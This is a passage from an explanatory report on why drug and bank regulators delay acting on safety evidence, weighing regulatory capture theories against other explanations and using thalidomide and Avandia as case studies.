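# Why regulators fail to act on safety evidence: drug and financial regulation, and what it suggests for overseeing AI

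## What drug and financial regulators do, and what counts as failing to act

Drug regulators decide which medicines companies may sell, and financial regulators supervise banks, brokers and markets. Both spend much of their time on evidence of danger, such as a cluster of liver injuries among people taking a new pill or an examiner's note that a bank could not survive a run. They usually act on such evidence or drop it for good reason, but in some well-documented cases they held it for years and did little, and people died or lost their savings. After the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, critics at a congressional hearing accused the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of moving too slowly on evidence of heart risk it had obtained in 2001, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

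The best-known explanation for such delays is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. There are several competing explanations. Which one is right also matters for AI, because people who want a regulator for advanced AI often look to these agencies as models. The AI Now Institute, a research group on AI policy, has studied the FDA as a possible model.

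### The life of a drug

The FDA oversees medicines, medical devices, cosmetics and much of the food supply in the United States. According to the AI Now Institute, its powers grew out of scandals. After a poisonous elixir killed more than a hundred people, Congress in 1938 barred companies from selling a new drug until they had submitted proof of its safety. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that the drug works.

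A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Reviewers have 30 days to object. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes the phases of the trials that follow. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 includes up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs get past the first phase, a third past the second and 25 to 30% past the third. Before applying for approval, a company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials.

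The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known risks, but much is still unknown at that point. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing at all among 3,000 volunteers. Most of the trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as MDedge reported in its coverage of work by Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues. Ross's team followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 32% of them, the agency later issued a safety communication or a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label), or the product left the market for safety reasons. There were 123 such events, of which only three were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events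 common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

Approval is therefore followed by postmarket surveillance, which means watching a product for harm once it is on sale. Companies must report a serious reaction within 15 days if the label does not already mention it, and doctors and patients may also send reports. By 2006 the FDA was receiving more than 400,000 reports a year. When its staff see a worrying pattern, they can gather more data, warn the public, change the label, restrict how pharmacies dispense the drug, or take it off the market.

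In 2006, GAO found that the FDA could withdraw a drug's approval but had no explicit authority to order most lesser steps, so officials had to negotiate with the company over the wording of a warning. By then, companies had withdrawn ten drugs for safety reasons since 2000, all voluntarily. The FDA had used its emergency power to suspend a drug as an "imminent hazard" only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. Congress expanded the FDA's powers in 2007, and the agency can now require a new label.

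### The life of a bank

A bank also needs a licence, called a charter in the US, from an authority that reviews its owners, managers and capital before it can open. Regulators then inspect it repeatedly. US regulators must carry out a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*.

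The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and one of the country's main bank supervisors, describes how bank examinations work. Examiners choose which risks to look at, tell the bank which documents and staff they want to see, test its processes and send a written report. The report lists weaknesses as supervisory findings, which are formal notices that the bank must correct something. A finding is called a "Matter Requiring Attention", or a "Matter Requiring Immediate Attention" if it is urgent. Examiners later check whether the bank has fixed the problem. If it hasn't, they can lower its rating or seek an enforcement action, ranging in severity from a private memorandum of understanding to a public cease-and-desist order. As a last resort, the authority that chartered the bank closes it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes it over, pays insured depositors and sells what remains.

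Findings and ratings are confidential, so outsiders generally learn what supervisors knew only from an inquiry after a collapse. The standard for a finding can also change, so the same weakness can be a formal finding one year and an observation the next. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, in February 2026 the Fed began to review every outstanding finding on safety and soundness, and it is closing those that do not meet a narrower test or downgrading them to "observations".

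Several other financial agencies appear throughout this report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets by checking what companies disclose, inspecting brokers and investment advisers, and suing over fraud. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American savings banks until 2011, when reforms after the financial crisis abolished it. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated almost the whole financial sector until 2013. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversees markets and how firms treat customers, while an arm of the Bank of England took over supervising the soundness of banks. Germany's BaFin supervises banks, insurers and securities markets.

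### Signals, false alarms and misses

Evidence of danger usually reaches regulators as a safety signal, which is information suggesting but not proving that a product, firm or practice may cause harm. The term comes from drug safety. Under the standard international definition, which *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* reproduces, a causal link need only be likely enough "to justify verificatory action", meaning that it is worth checking. The FDA posts new signals every quarter in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* and warns that a drug's presence on the list does not mean the drug has the risk. The list for January to March 2022 includes accidental exposure of children to Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The agency looked into it and decided that no action was necessary.

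A regulator can get a signal wrong in two ways. A false alarm is action against something that was safe, and a miss is a failure to act against something that was dangerous. (The statistical names are best avoided here, because writers number them in opposite directions. Approving a harmful drug is a type 1 error in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* and a type II error in a column by Williams (2018).)

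Both of those pieces come from critics who think the FDA worries far too much about misses, such as approving a harmful drug. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified and can sue, but patients who would have benefited from a delayed one mostly never find out, and nobody can count them with any confidence. AIDS patients, who organised and protested, were a rare exception. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) use behavioural economics to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the agency gives too much weight to errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse.

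This account of approval is persuasive, but it fits less well once a drug is on sale. A heart attack caused by a painkiller looks like any other heart attack, so until someone does a study, the victims of a failure to act are as hard to count as the patients who lacked a delayed drug. Acting against a drug that turns out to be safe, however, brings immediate complaints from the patients who rely on it and the company that makes it. Similarly, a bank's owners protest immediately if a regulator shuts it when it might have recovered, whereas the losses from leaving a doomed bank open surface later, perhaps under another official. An agency could easily be too strict with new products and too slow to act on old ones, so the two familiar complaints about the FDA do not contradict each other.

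### When a delay counts as a failure

To call a long gap between a safety signal and action a failure, one has to show what the agency knew, when it knew it, what powers it had, and what a reasonable regulator would have done with the same knowledge and powers. An FDA official who wanted a stronger warning in 2001 had to negotiate for it, so the law was responsible for some of the resulting delay. What counts as reasonable depends on how probable harm must be before a regulator intervenes, and people disagree about where that threshold should be.

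Raw figures on delay can mislead because they may count from a single doctor's letter. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal anywhere in the world, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier review of 95 drugs linked to deaths, puts the longest gap between first reported death and withdrawal at 56 years, for phenobarbital (1929 to 1985, when Sweden withdrew it). Doctors in many countries still prescribe phenobarbital for epilepsy, so the delay was not simply negligence. The more telling result in the 2016 review is that reactions are now discovered sooner after launch, but for drugs launched after 1960 the time from report to withdrawal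 has not consistently shortened.

Anyone who judges these cases already knows how they ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who have learned an outcome rate it as having been more likely all along, and are largely unaware that knowing it has changed their judgment (reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a decision similar to a regulator's. In their study, 76 Stanford students heard a half-hour recording about a city that had to choose whether to pay a bridge operator $100,000 each winter to prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The students were told to favour the operator only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who heard the case as a planning hearing, 24% wanted the operator. The others heard the same evidence as a trial after a flood,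 and 57% of them held the city liable, despite instructions to consider only what it could have known beforehand. Half of this second group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no measurable difference.

The experiment was small, and the students did not deliberate as a jury would. Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original finding have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's database of replications, lists one success, in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures since. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, also argues, against the courts, that outcomes have some value as evidence. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, and a supervisor whose top-rated banks keep failing has probably been rating them badly.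 But an inquiry cannot treat a collapse as proof that the warning was clear when it arrived.

A related difficulty is that inquiries select for disasters. Nobody commissions one into a signal that officials examined, judged weak and correctly ignored. Without those cases, one cannot tell whether the warning before a disaster stood out from the rest. In 2006, GAO chose four drugs for close study, all with significant safety problems, and cautioned that its findings could not be generalised to other drugs.

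*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) gives a partial count of how often the FDA acts on evidence about drug safety. It covers the 603 potential signals that the agency published between 2008 and 2019 from its database of adverse reactions. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them, including 93% of those at least three years old. It took action on 78% of the resolved signals, nearly always by changing the drug's label. These figures suggest that the FDA does not habitually fail to act on safety evidence, although a changed label may still be too weak a response. It is also hard to say how often the FDA was right. Among 57 resolved signals with relevant published research, the research supported the agency's action in 17.

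Bank supervisors also issue many warnings that are mostly not followed by serious trouble. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 457 findings open at large institutions and another 1,161 at smaller American ones, and it rated most of those firms satisfactory. Investigators looking into a bank failure will very likely see unresolved findings in the bank's file, but they would see them at many healthy banks too.

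### Thalidomide

The FDA's most famous success in acting in time began in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. The drug was already on sale in dozens of countries. West Germans were taking a million doses a day, and Merrell regarded American approval as a formality, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency.

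The law of the time helped the company, because a drug became legal automatically if the FDA did nothing for sixty days (Science History Institute, *The Woman Who Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions*). Kelsey had no data showing that thalidomide was unsafe, and she knew nothing of the birth defects then appearing in Europe (Scientific American, *Was Thalidomide Safe?*). But the application was poor. The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that the evidence "looked more like testimonials". So Kelsey asked for more data every sixty days.

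Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet. Merrell, the applicant, blamed poor diet. Kelsey asked what doctors testing the drug in the United States had seen, but many had kept no proper notes because the company had told them they "need not bother much about keeping records", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Merrell's representatives telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors. In May 1961 she reminded them in writing that the burden of proof lay with the applicant. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug that November, and Merrell gave up its application early in 1962.

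The legend is somewhat exaggerated. Warsh (2018), following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, stresses that Kelsey was part of a team applying new professional standards, not a woman alone against a corporation. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, point out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide, and had not rejected it, when the birth defects came to light. They also count 12 American victims, because Merrell had distributed the drug for trials, and blame myths about the episode for decades in which the FDA obstructed useful medicines.

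They are right about the chronology. Kelsey did not foresee the catastrophe, and if thalidomide had turned out to be harmless, her letters and requests would now look like more than a year of obstruction over a sleeping pill already widely used abroad. But her conduct was reasonable given what she knew in 1961. The company could not show that its drug was safe, and its answer on nerve damage was unconvincing. She also had an advantage that officials in most of the later cases lacked, because thalidomide stayed off the American market as long as she kept finding the application incomplete. When a drug is already on sale or a bank is already taking deposits, the public remains exposed to the danger while regulators ask for more data.

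## What regulatory capture means and how it can be shown

When officials leave a dangerous drug on sale or a failing bank open, critics often say the industry has captured the regulator. The charge has had several meanings since the 1950s, and they lead to different expectations about which regulators will delay and which firms will benefit. It is also hard to prove, because overworked or honestly uncertain officials can behave much like captured ones.

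### Bernstein, Stigler and Peltzman

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that as it grew older it would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". According to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), this letter helped inspire the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose 1955 book argued that independent commissions change as they age. In his account, a new commission has public support and is ready to fight. The public then loses interest, and the commission, left alone with the firms it regulates, gradually comes to protect them.

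If Bernstein was right, delay should be rare in young agencies and get worse as they age. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because the FDA had been reviewing the safety of new drugs for 22 years when Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation usually serves an industry from the start, because the industry seeks it out and has it designed and run for its own benefit. The industry wins because each of its few members has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses too little to bother finding out. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures that hurt substitute products, and price-fixing. Cash is often less attractive than it looks because it draws in new firms. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and Stigler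 reckoned that the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies if they had not had to share the money with new refiners.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

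Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase. His theory mainly explains why there is too much regulation, since companies that want protection from competitors want strict rules for newcomers. A company with a dangerous product, however, wants officials to leave it alone. The theory also fits poorly with the origins of drug regulation. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, essays on the article's legacy collected by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter notes that the established drug companies fought the American laws of 1938 and 1962 hard, although they stood to gain most from them.

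Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into mathematical form and softened it. The more a politician gives an industry, the more the people who pay for it object, so a politician who wants to stay in office stops short of giving the industry everything. On this view, an industry's advantage lasts only as long as the political balance that supports it. Peltzman saw such a balance shift. In 1971 he was on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had the plan killed because truckers and their union had frightened members of Congress. Four years later, with inflation high and the largest railroad bankrupt, Ford was president and made the same reform a priority.

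Peltzman's theory suggests that regulators will fail to act on safety evidence while the victims are scattered and unaware of each other, but will act quickly once a scandal makes inaction politically damaging.

### Laffont and Tirole's model of concealment

A legislature can cut an agency's budget or abolish it, so it is not obvious how an agency could keep serving an industry against the legislature's wishes. Laffont and Tirole (1988, published 1991) argued in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that an agency can do so because of what it knows. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a monopoly firm. The firm's costs are either high or low, and only the firm knows which. A legislature that doesn't know has to offer terms on which even a high-cost firm could survive, so a low-cost firm keeps the difference.

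The legislature therefore pays the agency to investigate. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and say that the search failed. If the proof shows low costs, the firm stands to lose its extra profit and will reward the agency for hiding it. Besides bribes, Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, friendships, an industry refraining from public criticism of the agency, and campaign money for politicians who have influence over the agency.

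Such favours are an inefficient currency. They may be illegal, a lavish dinner is worth less to an official than it costs the firm, and officials who care about public service will want more before they betray it. The model represents this waste by a number λ. To give officials a benefit worth $1, the firm has to spend $(1 + λ). The agency will report the truth only if

(1 + λ) × (reward for reporting − reward for silence) ≥ the firm's gain from silence.

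In other words, the firm must find it too expensive to make up what the officials would lose by keeping quiet.

The model is about costs, but the condition also applies to proof that a drug is dangerous. Suppose the drug's maker would keep $30 million of profit if the proof stayed hidden, and that it costs the maker $3 to provide a benefit worth $1 to the officials (so λ is 2). The maker can then offer them benefits worth at most $10 million to them. If reporting makes the officials only $4 million better off than silence, the maker can beat that for slightly more than $12 million and keep almost $18 million. The legislature can prevent this by raising the officials' extra reward for reporting to $10 million, by making favours harder to deliver (through ethics laws, for example) until each dollar of benefit costs the maker $7.50, or by reducing what the maker gains from silence to $12 million.

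Rewards cost taxpayers money, so in the model the legislature also reduces the firm's gain by offering a contract closer to simple reimbursement of costs. This leaves the firm less profit to hide but also less reason to be efficient. Under the best combination of measures nobody pays a bribe, but the threat of bribery still shapes the rules. The industry's influence may therefore have made a difference even when an investigator finds no bribes.

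In this model, the agency's power is its ability to hide information, which is valuable only to groups that want something hidden. Patients and depositors generally want dangers disclosed, so they have no reason to pay an agency that would have disclosed them anyway.

Taken literally, the model predicts far more concealment than there seems to be. Most civil servants earn the same salary whatever they report, so they gain roughly nothing extra by reporting, and almost any offer should persuade them to stay silent. Yet the FDA acted on most of the published signals it resolved. Officials evidently have reasons to report other than pay, such as professional pride, and firms cannot easily turn large profits into favours.

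Most safety signals also fall far short of the proof that Laffont and Tirole assume the agency holds. When evidence is ambiguous, officials who keep quiet can claim they were honestly unsure, and a large reward for reporting danger would tempt them to raise false alarms. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the legislature wants what is best for society, which they themselves call an oversimplification.

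### The Carpenter and Moss test

Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, both at Harvard, thought that scholars were finding capture far too readily. To the usual definition they add that the industry must steer regulation repeatedly, and by its own "intent and action". Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute and perhaps refute;
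- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry tried to bring this about, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the movement.

To show that capture kept a warning off a drug, a critic would first have to argue that, given what the agency knew at the time, a warning would have done more good than harm. The critic would then need to show that the agency departed from its plans or from its usual response to similar evidence. Finally, the critic would need evidence that the company tried to influence the decision, such as pressure on a reviewer's superiors shortly before they dropped the warning. Showing that the company profited or had a motive isn't enough. Olney's letter doesn't show that the Interstate Commerce Commission was captured, because it records only what one lawyer expected the commission to become.

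This approach rules out inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, a shortcut that Stigler recommended. Almost any regulation helps somebody, so finding beneficiaries doesn't show that the law was meant to help them.

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if industry influence makes regulation less useful but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation. Moss and Carpenter explain the difference with arithmetic in *Conclusion*, the book's closing chapter. A regulator might produce benefits worth $100 million a year at a cost of $40 million. If capture destroys $25 million of the benefit, the public still gains $35 million, so the capture is weak. If it destroys $70 million, the public loses $10 million, so the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that capture is weak or absent in most agencies,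 which would make fixing them better than abolishing them.

The kind of capture most relevant to delay is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which industry influence weakens rules or their enforcement. They believe that in recent decades it has become more common than the kind Stigler described, which blocks competitors. As a plausible example, they cite rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s by two federal bank regulators, one of them the Office of Thrift Supervision, that exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws.

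Even corrosive capture can be strong, because a regulator that does very little may be worse than none if people assume from its existence that somebody is checking. Olney thought the railroads benefited from roughly this kind of public reassurance. Deregulation would be an odd response to a lack of checking, so the remedy is to replace the agency. France did this with its drug regulator after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged heart valves.

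### Can any case pass?

One objection is that this test is too hard to meet. Engstrom points out in *Corralling Capture* that any charge of capture depends on a comparison with what an uncaptured agency would have done, and that people can defend almost any policy as being in the public interest. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and reads one of their footnotes as conceding that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss's closest case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which let in no new major airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article in 1971. Even there, they consider proof of the airlines' part in keeping competitors out elusive.

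Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may cause scholars to overlook real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. For example, scholars had long treated the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927 as a classic case of established stations shutting out rivals. When Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records, they found that radio engineers, manufacturers and listeners had all opposed a wider band, and that some of its strongest supporters were broadcasters.

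The test has been hard to follow, even in the book that proposed it. Wallach criticises Susan Webb Yackee's chapter on the US Department of Transportation for inferring capture from the industry's heavy involvement and consistent success in rule-making. Wallach objects that such data cannot distinguish capture from a business winning an argument on its merits without an account of what the public interest required.

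Evidence of capture is generally thin. Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) pointed to significant weaknesses in the research, and Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), still described evidence on capture's causes and consequences as scarce. Engstrom suggests that scholars may have looked for capture in rulemaking when they should have looked at enforcement. When an American agency writes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and take comments, so outsiders can follow the process. A decision not to enforce a rule is much harder to trace, and courts generally will not review it.

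This is a serious problem for studying delay, because failing to act on a warning is usually a quiet decision of this sort. The industry's part in such decisions is hardest to document in the setting where Engstrom worries most about capture. The three requirements are a sensible standard for proving capture, but capture may still have occurred in a case that doesn't meet them, especially if nobody with access to internal emails has investigated it.

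### Other explanations of delay

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warn that an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes for reasons other than capture. A regulator may delay for at least five other reasons: too few staff, too little skill, political orders, a wish to protect its reputation, and honest scientific doubt. Some of these causes leave different evidence.

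If an agency is slow because it has too few staff, it should be slow at everything, including work that the industry wants done quickly, and its delays should shrink after it hires more people. If it approves new products on time while its safety reviews pile up, somebody has chosen those priorities, and the next step is to find out who. A staff shortage does not rule out industry influence, however, because companies may have lobbied the legislature to keep the agency's budget small.

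Officials who lack skill will misread evidence about firms with no influence as well as about powerful ones, and they should raise some false alarms too. Their notes and emails should show confusion rather than reluctance. The SEC's repeated failure to detect Bernard Madoff's fraud is the best-known case in which investigators had to choose between incompetence and capture as the explanation. Heavy reliance on a company's own data is weak evidence either way. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, shows with a formal model that when a subject is complex enough, even a regulator devoted to the public interest will depend on industry for information and reach decisions that favour industry. It would be more suspicious if officials turned down good independent data that they could have obtained cheaply.

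If politicians cause a delay, its timing should follow elections and appointments. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied the US mine safety agency, which critics accuse of serving the mining companies until an accident forces it to act. According to Moss and Carpenter, Gordon and Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond any influence of the industry. They call this "conditional forbearance", meaning that the agency enforces the rules less strictly when elected leaders favour business, and more strictly when they don't or when a disaster has alarmed the public.

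The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is a harder case. Some of its staff took bribes and lavish gifts from oil companies. But Christopher Carrigan found that voters and legislators had also wanted more drilling, so the agency was doing what elected officials had asked when it opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development. The gifts show misconduct by particular officials and may have made inspections laxer, but they don't explain the agency's general preference for production. Even a minister's written order would not rule out capture if the industry had paid for the minister's campaign, because Carpenter and Moss's definition covers legislatures as well as agencies.

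An agency protecting its reputation will be slowest to act where it has already committed itself, for instance on a drug it approved against internal objections. It should act faster against a similar product that another body approved, even if the same company makes both. If the agency is captured, delay should depend on the company and its efforts to influence the agency, not on who approved the product. Publicity doesn't help much to distinguish the two explanations, since either kind of agency may act once newspapers report the problem.

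Honest doubt is the hardest explanation to distinguish from capture, because it can lead a regulator to act in ways that look exactly like favouritism. In the essay on Stigler, Carpenter explains that a regulator has more data on old, large companies than on new ones, and so can reasonably trust them more. Suppose a regulator has learned from experience that 5% of established companies' drugs are dangerous, compared with 20% of newcomers', and that a certain warning sign is four times as common with dangerous drugs as with safe ones. When the sign appears, the chance of danger rises to about 17% for an established company's drug and to 50% for a newcomer's. A regulator that intervenes whenever the chance exceeds 30% will act only against the newcomer, without favouring either company. Carpenter reports that a model of this kind fits the FDA's behaviour far better than Stigler's theory does.

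To distinguish a captured regulator from one that is learning from experience, a researcher could compare companies with similar safety records. If the bigger or better connected companies still got more time, learning from experience would not explain the difference. The researcher could also check whether officials recorded their doubts at the time, whether independent scientists with the same data shared those doubts, and whether the officials were equally sceptical of weak evidence that a product was safe.

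## How much evidence a regulator demands before it acts

A regulator that learns from experience still has to decide how likely harm must be before it intervenes. The 30% threshold in the last example was arbitrary. A better one would depend on how much harm results from intervening unnecessarily and how much from failing to intervene when needed.

Suppose a product has a probability p of being dangerous, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. A regulator that acts is mistaken only if the product is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. A regulator that does nothing is mistaken only if the product is dangerous, at an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

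p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 9), the threshold is 10%, and the regulator should sometimes act against products that are probably safe. Kamin and Rachlinski gave the students in their flood experiment the same 10% threshold.

For a medicine, F is mainly the harm to patients who lose a drug that was helping them. This harm is small if another drug works as well and large if nothing else does, so the same evidence could justify withdrawing one of a dozen painkillers but not the only treatment for a cancer.

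Regulators also have milder options than withdrawal, such as a warning. Suppose withdrawing a dangerous drug prevents nine times as much harm as withdrawing a safe one causes. Suppose also that a warning prevents half as much harm as withdrawal if the drug is dangerous, and causes a fifth as much if it is safe. Then a warning is better than doing nothing once the chance of danger passes about 4%, and withdrawal is better than a warning above about 15%. The regulator can also order a study and wait, but that makes sense only if the result could change the decision and will arrive before too many people are hurt.

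### Statistical significance and the chance of harm

Drug regulators more often ask whether a result is statistically significant. A result is significant at the 5% level if a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, complained to the Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004) that his agency had carried this standard over from approving drugs to monitoring them once they were on sale. He said the FDA regarded a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't, which he compared to leaving an umbrella at home unless the chance of rain was at least 95%.

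The analogies are mistaken because the 5% is the share of harmless drugs that would look harmful in such a study, not the chance that a drug that looks harmful is harmless. Suppose 1,000 drugs are under suspicion and 100 of them are dangerous. Studies that catch 80% of the dangerous drugs and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones will flag 80 dangerous drugs and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged drug has a 64% chance of being dangerous. If 500 of the 1,000 were dangerous, that chance would be 94%. The probability of harm after a significant result therefore depends on how likely the drug was to be dangerous before the study.

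Much of Graham's point still holds after the correction. A significance test takes no account of F or M, so it requires equally strong evidence for a drug with good substitutes and for one with none. Requiring strong evidence that a drug works protects patients from useless drugs, but requiring equally strong evidence that it injures people leaves them exposed to the drug while that evidence is collected.

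That can take a very large study. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of an event that normally strikes one patient in 1,000. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. The number of patients they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 0.001 and 0.002. The answer is about 23,500 per group. A trial with 1,500 patients in each group would expect three events among those on the drug and one or two among the others, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

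If a study is too small, its failure to find a danger is only weak evidence that a drug is safe. If studies detected only 20% of the dangerous drugs in the first example, they would clear the other 80 along with 855 harmless ones. A cleared drug would then have a 9% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 10% chance before it was studied. An official who took "not significant" to mean "safe" would be making a worse mistake than Graham's.

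### Avandia

The diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone) is a hard case because the evidence of danger was never conclusive and experts with the same data kept reaching different decisions. The FDA approved it in May 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Nissen (2013) notes in *Rosiglitazone* that the small trials before approval had also shown possible signs of heart trouble. In those trials, patients on the drug had 1.8 times the usual rate of events such as heart attacks, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.9 to 3.6.

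European regulators had similar data but were more cautious. They refused to allow Avandia as a first treatment on its own, and in 2000 approved it only as an addition to other drugs, according to Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*. They also had the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), commit to a heart safety trial, later called RECORD. The FDA took about eight years to decide that it needed such a trial. In 2001 it declined to approve Avandia for use with insulin because of the heart risks, and its reviewers asked for longer trials, but it approved the combination in 2003 without them.

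Graham's account of the FDA's standard was too sweeping, because in April 2006 the agency acted on evidence that was not statistically significant. A trial in patients with heart failure had found more heart attacks and chest pain among those on Avandia, and the FDA added the result to the drug's label because it thought the difference was clinically important.

That August, GSK gave the FDA a pooled analysis of 42 trials with about 14,200 patients. Reduced blood flow to the heart had caused problems in 1.99% of those on Avandia and 1.51% of the others, a ratio of 1.31 (1.01 to 1.70). GSK also supplied a study of 33,363 patients' insurance records that found no increase. The FDA told the public nothing about either for nine months. Von Eschenbach, then the agency's commissioner, told a House committee in June 2007 that the FDA had begun its own analysis because the two studies conflicted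 and GSK had pooled its patients improperly. He also worried that frightened patients would stop treatment and lose control of their blood sugar.

The cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski publicised Avandia's heart risk on 21 May 2007. Their paper, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007), combined 42 trials and found that Avandia (rosiglitazone) raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). Many of the trials came from a website where GSK had posted its results under a settlement with New York's attorney general, who had sued the company for failing to publish unfavourable trials of an antidepressant, as Nissen recalls in *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology*. The FDA issued a safety alert the day the paper appeared.

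The finding rested on few events, 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on Avandia and 72 among 12,283 others. Overall, Avandia patients had a slightly lower rate (0.55% against 0.59%). The increase appears only when one compares patients within each trial and then combines the comparisons. That is the right method, because one of the longest trials had twice as many patients on other drugs as on Avandia, and patients in a long trial have more time to have heart attacks. But it left the result sensitive to small changes. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of Avandia and its chemical relatives, reports that the increase was no longer statistically significant under other, arguably better, statistical corrections. Replying to one such re-analysis, Friedrich et al.'s *Rosiglitazone*, Singh and Loke pointed out that the estimated risk of a heart attack went up whichever method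 one used.

Nissen and Wolski also had reasons from outside the trials to suspect Avandia. The drug raised "bad" cholesterol by 18.6%. A related drug, muraglitazar, had caused more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in testing, and its maker had abandoned it.

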